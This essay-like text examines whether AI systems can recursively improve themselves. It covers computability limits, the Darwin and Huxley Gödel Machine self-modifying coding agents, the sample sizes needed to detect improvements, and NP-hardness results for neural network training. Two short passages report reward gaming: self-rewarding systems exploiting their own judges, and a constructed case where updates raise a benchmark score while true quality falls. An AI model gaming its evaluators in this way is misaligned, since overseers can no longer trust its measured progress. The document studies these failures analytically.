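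The limit on closed systems is real for facts that a system can't work out from what it has. According to *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026), Finzi and colleagues proved that if a system produces all its own signals about what counts as correct, it can't gain information about an external standard of correctness beyond what its initial input contained. For example, if someone secretly chooses one of two goals for an AI system, no amount of self-revision will reveal the choice, but a single truthful message will. Lu (2026), whose theorem appears below, uses this example to show when human input is necessary, and notes that the system may need no further help after that message.

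### Counting what a program could become

Yampolskiy also tries to prove directly that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program R1 can't solve some problem. If R1 could modify itself into a program that solves it, R1 could have made that modification as part of solving the problem. R1 could then solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. So R1 can't modify itself into a program that solves it.

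The argument uses "can solve" in two senses. In the premise, R1 can't solve the problem without changing itself. In the contradiction, R1 can solve it, but only if we count what it could do after changing into a different program. If we use the second sense throughout, the conclusion is true but trivial, because any ability R1 could ever gain counts as one it already has.

A program can improve itself by getting faster. Suppose R1 can't answer a certain type of question within a minute. It spends an hour rewriting itself, and the new version answers in a minute. This doesn't contradict R1's original limit, because the first answer took 61 minutes including the rewrite, but each later question takes only one minute. The argument that R1 can't improve itself would also imply that a student who can't solve an equation today can't learn how, because the learning could count as part of solving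 it.

There is some truth behind the second meaning. A reply in *A model of RSI*, the 2008 mailing-list thread about Mahoney's example, calls self-rewriting an illusion because program and data are interchangeable. We can describe any self-rewriting program as a fixed program that works on changing data, where the data are its later versions. The same is true of a computer that downloads new software, and that software can still be useful.

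Yampolskiy also worries that a system would need all of its memory to model itself and would have none left to record the result. Zhang and colleagues construct a program that simulates its own source code inside a virtual machine, so self-simulation is not contradictory in itself. They don't think today's language models have such complete access to themselves. On a computer with fixed memory, a full simulation may well not fit. But a system doesn't need a full simulation to test a new version of itself on a sample of tasks.

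### Limits on what any program can compute

The remaining arguments concern which questions a machine could answer with unlimited time. The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks yes/no questions by how far beyond ordinary computation they lie. The halting problem is on the first level, Σ<sub>1</sub>. The second level, Σ<sub>2</sub>, includes the question of whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs. Even a machine that could answer every halting question could not answer this one for every program.

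Yampolskiy reports Wiedermann's argument that human-level intelligence lies no higher than Σ<sub>2</sub> in the arithmetical hierarchy. Wiedermann argues that a machine with human-level intelligence is unlikely to reach higher levels, because the information it would need is not computable. Future machines would solve the problems humans can solve, much faster and more reliably, but would face the same kind of limit.

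Even if all of this is right, it leaves plenty of room for improvement. A machine that did everything human researchers do, but much faster and with fewer mistakes, would be a great improvement on both them and current AI. Similarly, a pocket calculator with unlimited memory and the ability to run programs could compute anything a supercomputer can, only more slowly. The argument would show that AI design stalls only if building the next better system required answering an uncomputable question, and Yampolskiy's account gives no reason to think it does.

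Lu (2026) proves a limit on self-modification in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. Let A be any source of answers that an agent can consult, such as a database. The agent can rewrite its problem solver, its evaluator and its improvement procedure any number of times. If the whole process correctly answers every instance of some yes/no question, then an ordinary program with access to A could have answered them too.

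One fixed program can run the first version of the agent, carry out every change the agent makes, and run the result. The entire history of self-improvement is then a single computation with access to A, so the agent cannot solve the halting problem for programs with access to A, however much it revises itself.

New sources of information can extend the limit, but the theorem then applies to A and the new source together. A fixed set of trained weights or a finite training set doesn't extend it, because a programmer could have written the same data into the original program.

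Lu gives an example of endless improvement under this limit. An agent has a slow method for answering a certain question about any number. At each stage it stores one more answer in a table, so the set of numbers for which it can answer quickly grows forever. Every version can answer exactly the same questions, so the agent's computability class never changes.

Lu also ran a small simulated experiment in which programs learned a hidden rule by asking a teacher yes/no questions. Partway through, the mix of inputs changed. Lu scored each program by the average share of inputs whose answers its questions had already settled before it finished learning. In the larger version of the task, a program that kept revising how it chose questions averaged about 50% after the change, against 9% for one that stayed fixed. A conventional greedy method, which always chose the most useful question for the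 current inputs, reached 53% and used far less computation. The experiment is too artificial to show how self-revision would work in AI research, and Lu doesn't claim that it does.

Lu states that the theorem doesn't limit how far or how fast practical improvement can go. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, says of an earlier version of Lu's work that, under its assumptions, internal revision can't produce the qualitative jump in capability that stories about recursive self-improvement take for granted. But the theorem rules out a jump from computable to uncomputable questions, which an AI system doesn't need to make to find a better training method or design a faster chip.

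Chen and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the survey, saying that none of the impossibility results limits the impact of bounded self-improvement combined with human direction. They conclude that open-ended improvement would need either a continuing supply of data, computing power or contact with the environment, or some ingredient that current architectures lack. AI developers already provide such a supply whenever they train a model on new data or test it on outside tasks.

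## Can improvements be tested when they cannot be proved?

The Gödel machine changes its own code only when it has a proof that the change is worth making. AI developers make a change, measure the results, and keep it if the results look good enough. Testing avoids the theorems that limit what can be proved, but measurements cost money and can mislead.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming problems. Each version is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The program changes only this code and keeps the language model fixed.

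The search starts from one simple agent and builds up an archive of its descendants. Each of the 80 iterations has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a problem that the parent failed to solve, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a set of benchmark problems. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

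This gate is very permissive, since a child that scores lower than its parent still gets in. The scores affect the search through the choice of parents. An agent that solves a fraction a of the problems and already has n working children is picked with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e<sup>−10(a − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + n).

A childless agent that scores 50% gets a weight of 0.5, and one that scores 20% gets about 0.05, so the search is about ten times as likely to pick the first. Once the first has nine working children, the search is about equally likely to pick either. The search keeps weak agents because they sometimes lead to strong ones. Two ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark scored lower than their own parents.

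Testing happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, each child first attempts 10 problems. If it can edit code, it attempts 50 more, and only the strongest agents go on to another 140. The score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified could view part of a file instead of all of it, make several attempts at a problem, and have a model choose between them. On the same 200 problems, the best open-source agent designed by people and checked by the benchmark's organisers scored 51.0%.

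Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to other settings. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% when they replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had not been used to evolve it, against the first agent's 14.2%. The gains of the agent that evolved on Polyglot carried over much less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8% on Polyglot, only slightly more than the first agent's 35.6%.

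To find out whether the agents had become better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with the first agent making every change. The best score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.0% to 39.0%. When they kept the self-improvement but dropped the archive, so that each agent built on the latest working version, the score reached only 23.0%. The first comparison is evidence that the process was recursive. But the full search took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed modifier cost about $10,000, so some of the gap may come from the extra spending.

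### Successors

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent which scores higher on coding problems will also be better at modifying itself. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption when they built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. If the assumption were exactly right, the correlation would be close to 1. For the Darwin Gödel Machine's method, it was 0.29 on 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 0.38 on Polyglot. An agent's benchmark score is therefore a weak guide to how well its best descendant will score.

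The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the successes and failures of an agent and all its descendants. It chooses a parent by drawing a random number for each agent from a range around the pooled success rate and picking the agent with the highest number. The range is wider when there are fewer results, so a new agent with one success in two attempts will sometimes be picked over an agent with 30 pooled successes in 60. The correlation with the descendants' best score rose to 0.78 and 0.63. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the advantage on the SWE-bench problems is smaller, at 0.51 against 0.41.

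It also tests agents on one problem at a time, so an agent that keeps failing uses little of the budget. With 800 problem attempts for each method, the best agent scored 56.7% on the 60 problems, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The search also used less than half the computing time. In a longer search over all 500 problems, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 problems from a related benchmark that were not used in the search, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

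Other successors change more of the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for keeping its archive and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

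It is hard to tell from published scores which successor is best. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites a score of 78.3% for *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) on the 60 problems, but that system used a different language model, so comparing that score with 56.7% reveals little about the search method.

Darzi and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They gave every method the same number of problem attempts, between 8,496 and 9,280 per run, repeated each search twelve times, and scored the winners on problems not used in the search. Their method predicts how good a change will be before testing it. With GPT-4o on a set of short Python problems, it scored 87.0%, compared with 85.1% for their version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule and 81.2% for the starting agent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods ran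 from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so even this many tests could not show which was better.

Chen and colleagues note that systems that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judges, so some gains in score are not real improvements.

### How many tests an improvement needs

Suppose we test two systems on n problems each, and both solve about half of them. Each system's result varies by chance, depending on which problems we pick. The difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error of about √(0.5/n), which is 7 percentage points for 100 problems.

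Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because two equally good systems would differ by that much only 5% of the time. They also want a good chance of detecting a real difference. For an 80% chance, known as 80% power, the true difference d has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting d = 2.8 × √(0.5/n) and solving for n gives

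n ≈ 3.9/d².

We need about 390 independent problems per system to tell a success rate of 50% from one of 60%. To tell 50% from 51%, we need about 39,000, which is a hundred times as many problems for an improvement one tenth the size.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $350 to test on 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, or about $6 per problem. At that price, testing two systems on enough problems to detect a ten-point improvement would cost about $4,600, and detecting a one-point improvement would cost about $460,000. With a cheaper model on Polyglot, 60 problems cost $5, and the one-point test would cost about $6,500. On SWE-bench Verified, the one-point test would also need far more than the 500 problems available. Repeating those 500 would average out the randomness in the model's answers, but it wouldn't show how the agent does on other problems.

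By this standard, the rise from 20% to 50% is far too large to be luck. The scores of 56.7% and 53.3% represent 34 and 32 solved problems out of 60. The standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so these two scores alone can't show that the Huxley-Gödel Machine is better.

Picking the best of many agents by test score tends to overstate how good that agent is. If 80 agents each solved half of all problems on average, the luckiest would score about 65% on a 60-problem test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on Polyglot scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. Testing the selected agent on new problems, as Darzi and colleagues did, removes this bias.

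Testing both systems on the same problems reduces the number of problems needed, because only those that one system solves and the other doesn't show a difference between them. If the systems differ on 10% of the problems, detecting a one-point improvement takes about 7,800 problems instead of 39,000. The inverse-square rule still applies as long as that 10% stays the same.

### Changes to training

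Changes to the agents above take little compute to test, because nobody has to train a new model to try a new tool. Changes to training methods take more. Two training runs with the same method but different random starting weights produce models of slightly different quality. Testing the models on more problems doesn't remove this variation, so we need more training runs.

Suppose scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of half a point, and a new method adds half a point on average. By the same reasoning as before, detecting the improvement takes about 16 runs with each method. If the new method adds only a tenth of a point, it takes about 390 runs with each. At $1 million per run, the first test would cost $32 million and the second nearly $800 million.

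Developers can test on small models, but then they must assume the improvement will also work on large ones. They can also test changes in bundles. If ten changes each raise the score by one point and the gains add up, testing all ten together takes about 390 problems per system, instead of the 39,000 needed to test one change alone. But developers won't learn which of the ten helped, and a harmful change can be adopted along with nine good ones.

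A developer can also accept weaker evidence. Suppose each proposed change is equally likely to add one point or take one away. The developer tests the old and new versions on 390 problems each and keeps whichever scores higher. The standard error of the difference is 3.6 points, so the better version scores higher only 61% of the time. Still, the system gains about 0.11 points per proposal on average, compared with 0.5 if the test were always right.

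This depends on the quality of the proposals. If fewer than about 39% of them are improvements, the same gate makes the system worse on average, because the harmful changes it accepts outweigh the helpful ones. If the developer kept a new version only when it led by at least 7 points, that threshold would fall to 21%, but the gate would reject about 95% of the real improvements.

### When the score rises and quality falls

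More tests reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. In Proposition 2, Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. Unlike their earlier theorems, this example doesn't involve anything trying to predict or deceive the gate.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and counts a task as solved only if the program finishes within a time limit. The first program can solve all ten, but never within the limit. Each update makes the program solve one more task within the limit, but also makes it fail another that it used to solve slowly.

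| Updates so far | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly | Failed | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that makes no errors in judging the benchmark score accepts all five updates, even though the program ends up solving half as many tasks. The proposition shows that this can happen, not that it is common. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for most tests and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer one, which would reveal the loss in this example. They don't know how quickly the loss could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.

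Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered it to leave only solvable problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had test cases that reject correct solutions, which is about one in six of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. An agent could therefore fail with a correct solution, or pass because its model had memorized the answer. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates the benchmark as flawed.

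A benchmark can also become too easy. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Evaluators can only compare two strong systems on tasks that at least one sometimes fails, and such tasks take longer to write and run as the systems get better.

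### Trade-offs and small errors

A faster subroutine that gives the same answers makes nothing else worse, so Yampolskiy's claim that "No change is strictly an improvement", because every gain in one area comes with a loss in another, is too strong. But trade-offs do occur. When Zhang and colleagues ran their search only on the Python problems in Polyglot, the resulting agent was slightly better at Python and worse at the other languages than an agent that had evolved on all six. It was still much better at the other languages than the first agent.

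Trade-offs require more testing, because a developer has to check every ability that matters. If a change may affect 20 abilities and the developer wants to detect a ten-point loss in any of them, the number of test problems per system rises from 390 to 7,800. Someone also has to decide how large a gain in one ability, such as chess, makes up for a loss in another, such as poker. This is fairly easy for a coding agent, because its users want working code, but much harder for a general-purpose system.

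Yampolskiy also worries that small bugs could accumulate over many generations, like harmful mutations, until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors. Because of the inverse-square rule, these bugs would be hard to catch one at a time. Detecting a bug that lowers the score by a tenth of a point takes about 3.9 million problems per system. But a hundred such bugs would together lower it by ten points, which could be detected with about 390 problems per system. Comparing the current version with a much older one, as well as with its parent, can therefore reveal this kind of decline with relatively few problems.

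His other concern is that a system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which he calls an unsolved problem. We already know how to do this for some abilities. A weak chess player can tell which of two grandmasters won a match, and a programmer can run a test suite on code that she couldn't have written. It is much harder to judge a research plan or a legal argument that is better than anything the judge could produce.

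### Progress with imperfect tests

Zhang and colleagues compare their method to evolution, which tries out mutations without verifying them in advance. Engineers and scientists also rely on limited tests. An engineer might approve a bridge design after load calculations and a few experiments, and a scientist might publish a result that later turns out to be wrong. Evolution, engineering and science have all produced large improvements this way.

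However, each has some way of correcting its mistakes. Evolution tests changes on whole populations over many generations. Engineers find out when a bridge cracks, and scientists find out when others try to build on a published result and fail. A change that passes one test still faces others later. A process that relies on a single benchmark lacks this protection. If the benchmark is consistently biased, every accepted change can push the system in the same wrong direction, as in Moser and colleagues' example.

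Some areas also have much better tests than others. In their survey, Chen and colleagues found that training a system on its own output works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where they can't. AI research lies in between. A developer can measure a model's error on new text very precisely, but it is much harder to measure the quality of the model's advice.

The comparison with engineers and evolution is also weak for rare but very serious failures. Evolution can continue even when most lineages die out. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, a developer would need about 30,000 tests that resemble real use closely enough for the failure to occur. A system can improve on average while such a flaw goes unnoticed.

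## In what sense is training a neural network NP-hard?

Critics who call AI design intractable also cite proofs, dating back to the 1980s, that training neural networks is NP-hard. The proofs are sound, but what they imply for AI design depends on which networks they cover, how exact a fit they require and where the hard examples come from.

### Can these weights exist?

The usual version of the problem is to decide whether any weights make a network with a given wiring produce the correct output for every input in a list of examples. Finding such weights is at least as hard as deciding whether they exist, because if a method quickly found them whenever they existed, we could run it and check whether the weights it returns work.

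In 1987, J. Stephen Judd proved that this question, often called the loading problem, is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and proposed solutions are quick to check. Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* recounts that the problem stays NP-complete even if the network only has to be right on two-thirds of the examples. But Judd's networks had irregular wiring, and their number of hidden nodes (the nodes between inputs and outputs) grew with the number of inputs. A small, regular network might still have been easy to train.

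Blum and Rivest showed that training is NP-hard even for a network with three nodes. The network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes that receive every input, and one output node. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs + if the sum exceeds a threshold, and − otherwise. The three nodes and their wiring are fixed, while the number of inputs can grow, and the number of examples grows roughly in proportion. Training means finding weights and thresholds that make the network classify every example correctly.

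### A seating plan as a training set

The proof translates set splitting, a problem already known to be NP-complete, into a network-training problem. Set splitting is like seating guests at two tables so that no clique on a given list sits entirely at one table. With three guests and the cliques {1,2} and {2,3}, one solution is to put guest 2 at table A and guests 1 and 3 at table B.

To turn this into a training problem, we create one input per guest. The network should output + for an empty room, − for each guest alone, and + for each clique. We assume for now that the output node outputs + only when both hidden nodes do. We then use the seating plan to set the weights, giving hidden node A weight −1 for each guest at table A and weight 3, the number of guests, for everyone else. We do the same for node B with table B. Both thresholds are −1/2.

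| Example | Input | Correct output | Sum at node A | Sum at node B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0 0 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Guest 1 | 1 0 0 | − | 3 | −1 |
| Guest 2 | 0 1 0 | − | −1 | 3 |
| Guest 3 | 0 0 1 | − | 3 | −1 |
| Clique {1,2} | 1 1 0 | + | 2 | 2 |
| Clique {2,3} | 0 1 1 | + | 2 | 2 |

Each lone guest falls below −1/2 at one node, and everything that should get + passes both, so the weights fit.

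The translation also has to work backwards, so that any weights that fit the examples give a legal seating plan. Each lone guest must fail at one of the nodes, so we seat the guest at the table with that node's name. Suppose this put both members of the clique {1,2} at table A. The empty room passes node A with a sum of 0, so node A's threshold t is negative. Guests 1 and 2 both fail there, so each has a weight of t or less. Their weights add up to at most 2t, which is below t, so the clique would fail too. But the correct output for the clique is +, so guests 1 and 2 cannot both be at table A.

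If we add the clique {1,3}, no seating plan exists, because two of the three guests must share a table. So no weights fit the examples either. Blum and Rivest add three more inputs and six more examples to rule out other ways for the output node to combine the hidden nodes. A fast method for deciding whether this network can fit a given list of examples would then solve every set-splitting problem quickly.

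### Changing the network

A different network can fit the same examples easily. It is a single threshold node that receives the product of every pair of inputs as well as the inputs themselves. We set the weight of each input to −1, the weight of each product to 2 and the threshold to −1/2. If k guests are in the room, the sum is −k + k(k − 1), which is 0 for an empty room, −1 for one guest, 0 for two and 3 for three, and keeps growing. The node therefore classifies every example correctly in any seating problem whose cliques have at least two members, including the impossible one, and we did not have to search for the weights. To fit the six extra examples, we only need a different weight on one product of the three extra inputs.

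This node reveals nothing about whether a seating plan exists. But someone who only wants correct outputs doesn't need to know that.

Blum and Rivest prove that training is also NP-complete for a version of their network that answers + when its two hidden nodes disagree, if inputs can take three values. But a single node that also receives all the pairwise products of the inputs can fit any examples that this network can, and linear programming, a standard fast method, finds its weights. The hidden nodes disagree when one node's sum is above its threshold and the other's is below, so the product of the two differences between sum and threshold is negative. Expanded, that product is a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products, which one node can compute. For a network with 100 inputs, the single node needs about 5,000 inputs.

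Blum and Rivest conclude that a training problem that is hard for one network may be easy with a different network and input encoding. This leaves a large gap in the search objection, because the theorem assumes a fixed network and an AI designer is free to choose one.

### Modern units and approximate fits

Threshold nodes are no longer popular because their output is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* (DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995) extends the hardness result to a three-node network with a continuous unit. According to the paper, the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of inputs is constant.

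In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) studied networks that add or subtract the outputs of k rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Training means minimising the average squared error on the examples, where k is fixed but the numbers of inputs and examples can grow. Their results depend on the accuracy required.

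| Accuracy demanded | One ReLU | Two or more ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit, when one exists | Fast | NP-hard |
| Smallest possible error | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Within a constant multiple of the smallest error | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Within ε of the smallest error, with bounded weights and outputs | 2<sup>O(1/ε²)</sup> × a polynomial | 2<sup>O(k⁵/ε²)</sup> × a polynomial |

If a single unit can fit the data perfectly, linear programming can find its weights, because each example gives a linear condition. A positive output fixes the weighted sum exactly, and an output of 0 requires the sum to be zero or negative. When no perfect fit exists, we also have to choose the examples on which the unit should output 0, and there can be exponentially many ways to do so. With two or more units, even a perfect fit is hard to find. It is therefore also hard to get within a constant multiple of the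 smallest error, because when a perfect fit exists, that error is zero and so is any multiple of it.

The last row is more favourable, because the running time grows only polynomially with the data when the number of units and the tolerance ε are fixed. But the factor that depends on those two values can be enormous. Ignoring constants, it is 2<sup>100</sup> for a single unit and a tolerance of 0.1. Goel and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid an exponent of this order on all data, under a new assumption about how hard it is to find dense clusters in graphs. Accepting a rough answer therefore helps in the worst case, but not enough to make training fast.

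A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to run. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) describes an earlier algorithm that finds the best weights for one hidden layer of ReLUs in about m<sup>wn</sup> steps, with m examples, n inputs and w units. This is polynomial in m if w and n are constants, but for 10 inputs, 10 units and 1,000 examples it is around 10<sup>300</sup> steps. The paper extends the polynomial-time guarantee to deeper networks in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. Whether it holds for every network of constant size is still unknown.

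### Harder than NP, on paper

We can write down a solution to an NP-complete problem briefly and check it quickly. But a neural network's weights are real numbers, and some real numbers have no finite decimal expansion. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. For example, x² = 2 has real solutions, but their decimal expansions never end. Problems equivalent to it are called ∃ℝ-complete. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and most theorists believe they are harder.

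Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that training belongs to this class. To see where the equations come from, suppose an input reaches an output through one hidden node, with weight a on the first connection and b on the second. If each node passes on its weighted sum, the output is ab times the input, so a training example with input 1 and output 1 forces ab = 1. The proof combines such conditions to encode whole systems of equations in the training data. It uses networks with one hidden layer and three outputs, which must fit every example exactly.

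They acknowledge the theorem's limits. They chose the wiring to make training difficult, they don't know whether getting close to the smallest error is as hard, and practical systems use numbers of 32 bits or fewer. They treat the theorem as an indication of practical difficulty, "but not as an ultimate truth".

*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed the first limitation. Its networks have two inputs, two outputs and a single layer of ReLUs, with every connection between neighbouring layers. The numbers of hidden units and examples grow, and the fit must again be exact. The proof represents each unknown by the slope of one stretch of the function that the network computes, rather than by a weight. Examples placed where several such stretches overlap make the slopes satisfy an equation. Some of the resulting training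 problems have only irrational solutions, even though all the data are whole numbers.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the problem, though. With one output instead of two, the problem is in NP. If the hidden units outnumber the examples, and no two examples pair the same input with different outputs, a perfect fit always exists.

The extra difficulty of ∃ℝ depends partly on allowing weights of unlimited precision. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, instead required weights to be fractions that take a reasonable number of bits to write down. Training deep ReLU networks is then NP-complete, so the extra difficulty disappears. Training remains harder for units that compute a polynomial such as x². Squaring roughly doubles the number of digits, so squaring 3 in 50 successive layers gives a number with over 500 trillion digits. For deep networks of such units, they proved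 that training is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a satisfiability formula, though their proof uses an unusual measure of error. They describe their model as closer to practice than exact real numbers, but still some way from it.

The step from NP-hard to ∃ℝ-complete changes little for the search objection. A designer who can't solve every instance of an NP-hard problem is no worse off if the exact version is even harder, and engineers don't need weights with infinitely many digits.

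### Predicting by any method

All these theorems concern finding weights that make a given network fit given examples. But people train networks to make good predictions about new cases, and they don't mind what form the predictor takes. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) point out in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* that there is no reason to limit the search to one architecture if another predicts almost as well. Theorists call dropping this limit improper learning. For a single ReLU with bounded weights, Goel and colleagues compare an exponent of order 1/ε² for learners that must return a ReLU with one of order 1/ε for learners that may return anything. At a tolerance of ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants, the comparison is 2<sup>100</sup> against 2<sup>10</sup>.

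But if certain ciphers are secure, there are prediction tasks on which every fast method fails. In one such cipher, anyone can encrypt a 0 or a 1, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it.

1. An attacker encrypts thousands of 0s and 1s and labels each coded message with its original bit.
2. The attacker gives these examples to a learning program.
3. If the resulting predictor is right about new coded messages, it can read them without the key.

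Suppose a small neural network could decrypt messages, with the secret key built into its weights. Then any fast method that learns every such network from examples would break the cipher. If the cipher is secure, no such method exists, whatever kind of predictor it produces.

Livni and colleagues apply results of this type to networks with one hidden layer. The examples come from a small network of this kind, so a perfect predictor exists, and the learner only needs to keep its error on new cases below a fixed level. The worst case is over both that network's weights and the distribution of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise states that such networks can encode cryptographically hard prediction problems if nothing is assumed about the data, but that this doesn't show that practical networks can't be learned.

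Even if natural data are simpler than coded messages, that alone does not make learning easy, because later theorems cover inputs that follow a simple bell-curve distribution. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves that ReLU networks with two hidden layers are still hard to learn from such inputs to sufficiently small error, assuming that Learning with Rounding, a standard cryptographic problem, is hard. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for one hidden layer when the outputs contain a little random noise. For learning to be easy, the hidden network that produces the outputs has to be simple as well.

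These theorems rest on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP because, as Goel and colleagues explain, deriving them from P ≠ NP alone would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard complexity classes that theorists believe are distinct. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) gets around this by counting examples as well as time. It uses NP-hardness to show that a fast learner needs more examples than a slow one.

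The cryptographic theorems are the strongest support for the search objection in this area, because they show that no fast learner can master certain tasks, whatever its architecture. One such task is reading coded messages without the key. People can't do that either, and an AI system can get much better at programming or chemistry without learning to do it. Whether human behaviour itself is this hard to learn is a separate question, and the theorem about it is disputed.

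### Where gradient descent stops

Gradient descent starts with some initial weights, measures the slope of the error, takes a small step downhill and repeats. It can settle only at a stationary point, where the slope is zero, or at the edge of the allowed region. A stationary point may be the bottom of a valley or a saddle, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others.

Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, determined how hard it is to find such a resting point. No polynomial-time algorithm can find the lowest point, or even the bottom of some valley, unless P = NP. But on a bounded region, at least one resting point always exists, and we can check a candidate quickly. Problems with these two features can't be NP-hard unless some widely held beliefs about NP are wrong, so theorists compare them with other problems whose solutions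 are certain to exist.

One class, PLS, contains problems solvable by repeatedly moving to a better neighbour. The search must end because there are finitely many positions, but it may take exponentially many moves. Another class, PPAD, contains problems solvable by following a path from a known start through a huge network. The path must also end, but it may be exponentially long. Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding a resting point of gradient descent is exactly as hard as the hardest problems that belong to both classes. This intersection turned out to equal CLS, a class that others had defined for continuous local search and expected to be smaller.

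The theorem holds even with only two weights, each between 0 and 1. The function being minimised can be any smooth function that a suitable arithmetic circuit computes, and need not be the error of a neural network on any data. The theorem also requires extreme accuracy. Suppose the slope never changes faster than at rate 1, and the error starts at most 1 above its minimum. If no step hits the edge of the weights' allowed range, each step of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size lowers the error by at least half the square of the slope. While the slope is above ε, each step therefore lowers the error by at least ε²/2, so there can be at most 2/ε² such steps, whatever the number of weights. That is 20,000 steps for ε = 0.01 and 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> for ε = 10<sup>−15</sup>. Fearnley and colleagues acknowledge that their result needs accuracy like that in the second example, and that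 gradient descent solves the problem in polynomial time otherwise.

According to *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* (2026), the problem is PLS-complete on the whole plane, so it is at least as hard without edges. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) studies a setting closer to real training, in which a model learns to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. For several standard contrastive objectives, finding even a local optimum is PLS-hard or CLS-hard, and on some instances gradient methods need exponentially many steps.

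Checking whether a point is stationary can also be hard when the error has kinks, as it does with ReLUs. Where many units are exactly at their kinks, the slope depends on the direction, and there can be exponentially many combinations to examine. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) proves that detecting nearly stationary points is NP-hard for a small network of a kind used in image processing, trained on a single example. The tolerance is a constant, so the hardness doesn't depend on requiring extreme accuracy.

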